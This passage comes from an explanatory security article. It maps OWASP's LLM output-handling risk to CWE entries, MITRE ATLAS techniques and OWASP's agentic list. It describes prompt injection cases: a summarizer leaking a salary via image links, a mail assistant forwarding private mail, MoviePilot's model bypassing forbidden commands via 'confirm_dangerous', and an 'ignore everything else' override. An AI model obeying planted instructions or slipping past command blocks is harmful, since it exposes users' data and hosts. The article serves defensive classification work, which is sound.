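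The overlap causes more trouble when people use the entries as labels. Two testers can file the same flaw under different numbers, and a developer who looks up only the number in the report may get the less effective remedy. A developer who looked up the deleted database under output handling in the 2025 list would find advice to use parameterized queries, but not to restrict the database account.

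### Components and actors

According to Invicti, OWASP limited its 2026 list to models that work as components inside an application. Models that work as actors, with tools, memory between sessions and effects on other systems, belong to OWASP's separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* dates the first edition of the agentic list to December 9, 2025. The risks on that list include goal hijacking, tool misuse, privilege abuse, memory poisoning and rogue agents.

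Mend.io suggests sorting systems by whether they can call tools or other software, whether they remember anything between sessions, and what they can write to and what depends on that. These criteria are more useful than asking whether a product is an "agent", because companies use that word loosely.

Mend.io also says developers should "move to" the agentic list once a model starts taking actions. That is misleading if it implies abandoning the LLM list, since Invicti reports that OWASP considers neither list complete on its own. Using both makes sense because, as the networking company A10 Networks points out, every agent inherits the risks of its model. For example, a coding agent that prints an unsafe escape sequence to a terminal has the same output handling flaw as a simple chatbot that does so.

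The division between the LLM and agentic lists isn't clear-cut, because Excessive Agency remains in the LLM list, and a model that can send email or delete documents already seems to be an actor. OWASP cross-references the agentic list from that entry, so developers at least know where to look.

Agents also turn the chain from input to action into a loop. OWASP says an agent-based system typically calls a model repeatedly and uses earlier outputs to direct later calls. One model's output can become another model's input, and OWASP lists a compromised peer agent as a possible source of prompt injection.

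Encoding can protect a browser and parameterized queries can protect a database, but no equivalent exists for a language model. If an application passes output to another model, harmful output can therefore act as a prompt injection even after the application has checked its format. Limiting what the second model can access and do is a more dependable protection.

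## How does the entry map to CWE and MITRE ATLAS?

OWASP's output handling entry has no exact counterpart in MITRE's CWE or ATLAS catalogues. The OWASP entry describes a risk to an application, CWE lists types of mistake in software, and ATLAS lists techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Several mistakes can create the same risk, and attackers can exploit one mistake in several ways.

When the chatbot page runs a greeting script instead of displaying it, OWASP classifies the flaw as improper output handling. In CWE, it is CWE-79, cross-site scripting, just as it would be if the script had come from a visitor's comment. No ATLAS technique applies because there was no attack.

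OWASP names XSS, SQL injection and path traversal on its page for the 2025 entry, but gives no CWE numbers or links to ATLAS. The only formal identifier on the page is CVE-2019-20634, in the reading list at the end. Its number dates from four years before the first LLM list.

### CWE-1426

The closest CWE entry by name is CWE-1426, Improper Validation of Generative AI Output. Members of the CWE program's AI working group wrote it in June and July 2024, and MITRE published it in CWE 4.15 on July 16. According to the entry, the group preferred to publish quickly and add to the text later. The entry's references include OWASP's LLM02.

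CWE-1426 applies when a product uses a generative AI component whose output it can't directly control, and doesn't adequately check that the output fits "the intended security, content, or privacy policy". It is broader than OWASP's entry in that it also covers content policy violations, such as a support chatbot insulting a customer, even when no browser or database misinterprets the output.

CWE-1426 is also narrower than OWASP's entry, which covers both validation and encoding. MITRE limits CWE-1426 to validation. If a page displays a model's reply without encoding it, the mistake falls under CWE-116, Improper Encoding or Escaping of Output.

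MITRE's remedies differ from OWASP's too. MITRE recommends running the AI component without special privileges, comparing outputs by meaning, monitoring them with an external "guardrail", and training the model on good and bad examples. It omits output encoding and parameterized queries, the most dependable measures in OWASP's text. Both belong to older CWE entries, so the omission is consistent, but a developer who reads only CWE-1426 won't find them.

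MITRE discourages analysts from assigning CWE-1426 to real vulnerabilities. It gives two reasons: the entry may change substantially, and people often misinterpret it. It asks analysts to look for the root cause and suggests three alternatives:

- CWE-77, command injection, for most prompt injection attacks that add prompts to the model's input or output. If the command goes to the operating system, CWE-78 may fit better.
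- CWE-94, code injection, when the application feeds output directly into a component that executes code.
- CWE-116, when the product should have encoded or escaped the output.

This is good advice, because a developer should be able to tell from a CWE number what to fix. CWE-79 points to output encoding, while CWE-1426 indicates little more than that a model's output wasn't properly checked. MITRE also uses the numbers to compile its list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, which takes account of how common and severe each one is. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) describes the choice of overly broad or discouraged entries as a common problem for that list. If analysts filed XSS under an AI label, XSS would look rarer than it is.

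MITRE's list of changes for CWE 5.0, released on October 28, 2026, includes new notes on maintenance and research gaps for CWE-1426, but no change to the warning about when to use it.

### The comparison with second-order SQL injection

In its notes on CWE-1426 up to version 4.20, MITRE compared many prompt injection vulnerabilities to second-order SQL injection, in which a program first stores an attacker's text safely instead of putting it straight into a query, as in ordinary SQL injection. Another part of the program later reads the text back and puts it into a query without precautions, because it came from the program's own database.

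Suppose someone registers with the username `admin'--`. The sign-up form stores it correctly. When that person changes their password, the program builds a query around the stored name. The apostrophe ends the name early and the two hyphens make the database ignore the rest of the line, so the program changes the password of the user `admin` instead.

Developers can make the same mistake with a language model. Its output looks trustworthy because it comes from a component inside the application, even though a stranger supplied the input. According to MITRE, the "only difference" from a typical injection attack is often that the vulnerable component gets its input from the model instead of directly from the attacker.

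The comparison understates one problem, which is that a model can write dangerous text that nobody typed, while a database only returns the text it stored. For example, an attacker can ask in plain English for a script that opens a dialog box, and a filter that searches the request for `<script>` won't catch it.

MITRE's example of CWE-1426 is a graphical interface for ChatGPT that validated users' input but didn't properly sanitize or validate the model's output, which led to XSS. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, identifies the flaw as CVE-2024-3402 in *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*. MITRE describes it as a chain, a series of weaknesses that together make an attack possible. In this chain, improper validation of the output (CWE-1426) leads to XSS (CWE-79). The chain is more informative here than either number alone because it identifies both where the untrusted text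 came from (CWE-1426) and what the browser did with it (CWE-79).

### CWE-1427 and the CVE counts

CWE-1427, Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting, applies when an application builds its prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish the developer's instructions from a user's text. MITRE published it in CWE 4.16 on November 19, 2024, and allows analysts to assign it to real vulnerabilities, so the first suggestion under CWE-1426 is out of date. CWE-77 isn't wrong for prompt injection, since CWE-1427 is a more specific type of CWE-77, but MITRE generally prefers the specific number.

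MITRE's *CWE-1427* includes an example in which an attack works even though the output is handled correctly. A program accepts two CWE numbers, asks a chatbot to explain the difference, and encodes the reply for HTML. An attacker types a CWE number followed by an instruction to ignore everything else and write a pirate poem about a parrot. The page safely displays an explanation and then a haiku. MITRE's fix is to accept only "CWE-" followed by digits, which works well here but wouldn't help a chatbot that has to accept ordinary sentences.

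One incident can involve both weaknesses, and the output weakness is easy to overlook. In another of MITRE's examples, a library that uses a model to generate SQL also produced code to visualize the results. An attacker could alter the prompt to make the library run any Python code instead. MITRE describes this as a chain from CWE-1427 to CWE-94. CWE-1426 would fit between them, since the library ran the model's output without checking it adequately.

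Far more CVE records cite CWE-1427 than CWE-1426. GCVE listed three records for CWE-1426 on July 17, 2026. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 19 for CWE-1427 in mid-October, and the page of the same name from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, listed 29 on November 17. The counts of 3 and 19 aren't directly comparable because they come from different dates. At least four of the 19 records appeared after July, so CWE-1427 probably had no more than 15 when CWE-1426 had three.

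Even a comparison on the same day wouldn't measure how common the two flaws are, because MITRE discourages one label and allows the other, which could produce a large gap by itself. The three records for CWE-1426 also omit CVE-2024-3402, MITRE's own example of it.

The three that do cite it are a mixed group:

- CVE-2025-31363 fits well. The workplace chat program Mattermost didn't restrict which domains its model could contact, so a logged-in user could steal data through a prompt injection.
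- CVE-2025-62453 may fit. Microsoft says only that improper validation of AI output in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code let an attacker bypass a security feature.
- CVE-2025-55074 looks like a mistake. A Mattermost plugin failed to enforce access permissions, which let users find out when others had read a channel. The description doesn't mention model output at all.

Some records for CWE-1427 describe output handling failures. MoviePilot, an open-source program that reads web pages and torrent data, had a tool that passed commands from its model to a system shell. The model could bypass the program's list of forbidden commands by setting the `confirm_dangerous` option to true. An attacker could therefore run commands on the host machine by planting instructions in a web page.

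CVE-2026-77931 matches the first of OWASP's common examples, in which output goes directly to a shell. It has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. The record cites only CWE-1427, so a search for output handling flaws under CWE-1426 would miss it. MITRE cautions that indirect prompt injection may have a different root cause.

### The AI view in CWE 4.20

On April 30, 2026, MITRE added *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a CWE view for products that use or support AI. A view is a selection of CWE entries on one subject. This one contains 17 weaknesses in two categories, which MITRE has called "groupings" since CWE 5.0.

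Only four of the 17 weaknesses are specific to AI. Besides CWE-1426 and CWE-1427, they are CWE-1434, which covers badly chosen settings for running a generative model, and CWE-1039, which covers recognition systems that can be fooled by altered images or sounds. The other 13 are general software weaknesses, including XSS, path traversal and SSRF. This supports the idea behind OWASP's entry, that web developers already know most of the dangerous sinks.

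The view lists "Excessive Agency" as another name for CWE-250, Execution with Unnecessary Privileges, and "prompt injection" as another name for CWE-1427. It doesn't list "Improper Output Handling" as a name for any weakness. The closest match is "Output Validation", one of the other names for CWE-116. This is confusing because CWE-1426 is the entry with "validation" in its title.

MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* notes that it is "still difficult to distinguish" common AI attacks from the weaknesses underneath them. Much recent research has concentrated on attacks or on how AI systems work, and many public reports of AI vulnerabilities involve weaknesses found in most kinds of software. In the MoviePilot case, for example, "prompt injection" describes how the attacker got in, but the weakness the developer needs to fix is an unrestricted shell tool.

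### OWASP's five examples in CWE terms

The five common examples in the 2025 list match older CWE entries fairly well. OWASP names the weakness in three of them, so their CWE numbers are easy to find. The other two matches are inferences from OWASP's descriptions.

| Example in the 2025 list | Closest CWE entry | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|
| Output goes into a shell, `exec` or `eval` | CWE-78 (operating system command injection) for a shell; CWE-94 (code injection) for `exec`; CWE-95 (eval injection) for `eval` | Inferred: OWASP names only the result, remote code execution |
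| A browser interprets JavaScript or Markdown from the model | CWE-79 (XSS) | OWASP names XSS |
| A database runs the model's SQL without proper parameterization | CWE-89 (SQL injection) | OWASP names SQL injection |
| Output becomes part of a file path | CWE-22 (path traversal) | OWASP names path traversal |
| Output goes into an email template without escaping | CWE-116 (improper encoding or escaping) | Inferred: OWASP names only the possible result, phishing |

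The email match is the least certain. CWE-1336 is more exact if the output contains template commands that the template engine runs. The SQL match, CWE-89, was missing from MITRE's AI view in version 4.20, so a developer who used the view as a checklist would have found path traversal but not SQL injection.

The database account in the deleted-database scenario has more rights than it needs, so the scenario fits CWE-250 better than CWE-89 and Excessive Agency better than output handling.

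CWE-1426 is more useful for the image links that OWASP added to the entry in 2026 than for the five examples, none of which needs it. Nothing runs as code when a chat window loads an image link, so none of the numbers in the table applies. But the application has let through output that breaks its privacy policy, which CWE-1426 covers.

### Attack techniques in ATLAS

The ATLAS mapping depends on what the attacker does, so one flaw can match different techniques in different attacks. The kinds of technique closest to the entry seem to be prompt injection, response rendering and tool invocation.

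The web page summarizer that leaks a salary involves two ATLAS techniques. Prompt injection controls the reply, and response rendering sends the salary out when the browser loads the image linked in the reply. Response rendering is the closest ATLAS technique to improper output handling because it depends on the program loading whatever the reply links to.

The attack that makes the mail assistant forward private messages combines prompt injection with tool invocation, in which an attacker gets a model to use its tools. The main flaw in that case is excessive agency. In MoviePilot, the same combination also exploits poor output handling, because the tool passes the model's text to a shell. Matching an attack to tool invocation therefore isn't enough to determine which OWASP entry applies.

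Other cases, such as the delete command without quotation marks, involve no attacker, so no ATLAS technique applies. ATLAS is more useful to a team that tests or monitors a system, because it describes what an intruder might try next, while CWE is more useful to a developer fixing the code.

D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, has an experimental page for CWE-1426 titled *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*. The page lists no related attack techniques either, and no countermeasures.

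### OWASP's appendix and crosswalk

OWASP published its own mappings in 2026. OWASP (2026) says that its new list connects the risks to frameworks including CWE and ATLAS. There are nine in all, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, and Cyber Security News places the mapping in Appendix A and names eight of them:

- OWASP's own lists for agentic applications and for data security in generative AI
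- MITRE's CWE, ATLAS and ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general
- two documents on AI risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)
- the AI Controls Matrix of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group

The NIST documents and the controls matrix are mainly for organizations that need to show they manage their risks.

On September 1, OWASP followed the appendix with a larger, open-source tool, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026). It maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS and the EU AI Act. Controls are measures an organization takes against a risk, such as limiting an account's permissions. The crosswalk is therefore better suited to checking a security program for gaps than to diagnosing a particular flaw.

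A table in Cyber Security News wrongly lists LLM10 in the 2026 list as Unbounded Consumption, which was LLM10 in the 2025 list. A reader who relied on the table could apply controls for excessive computing costs to unchecked output.
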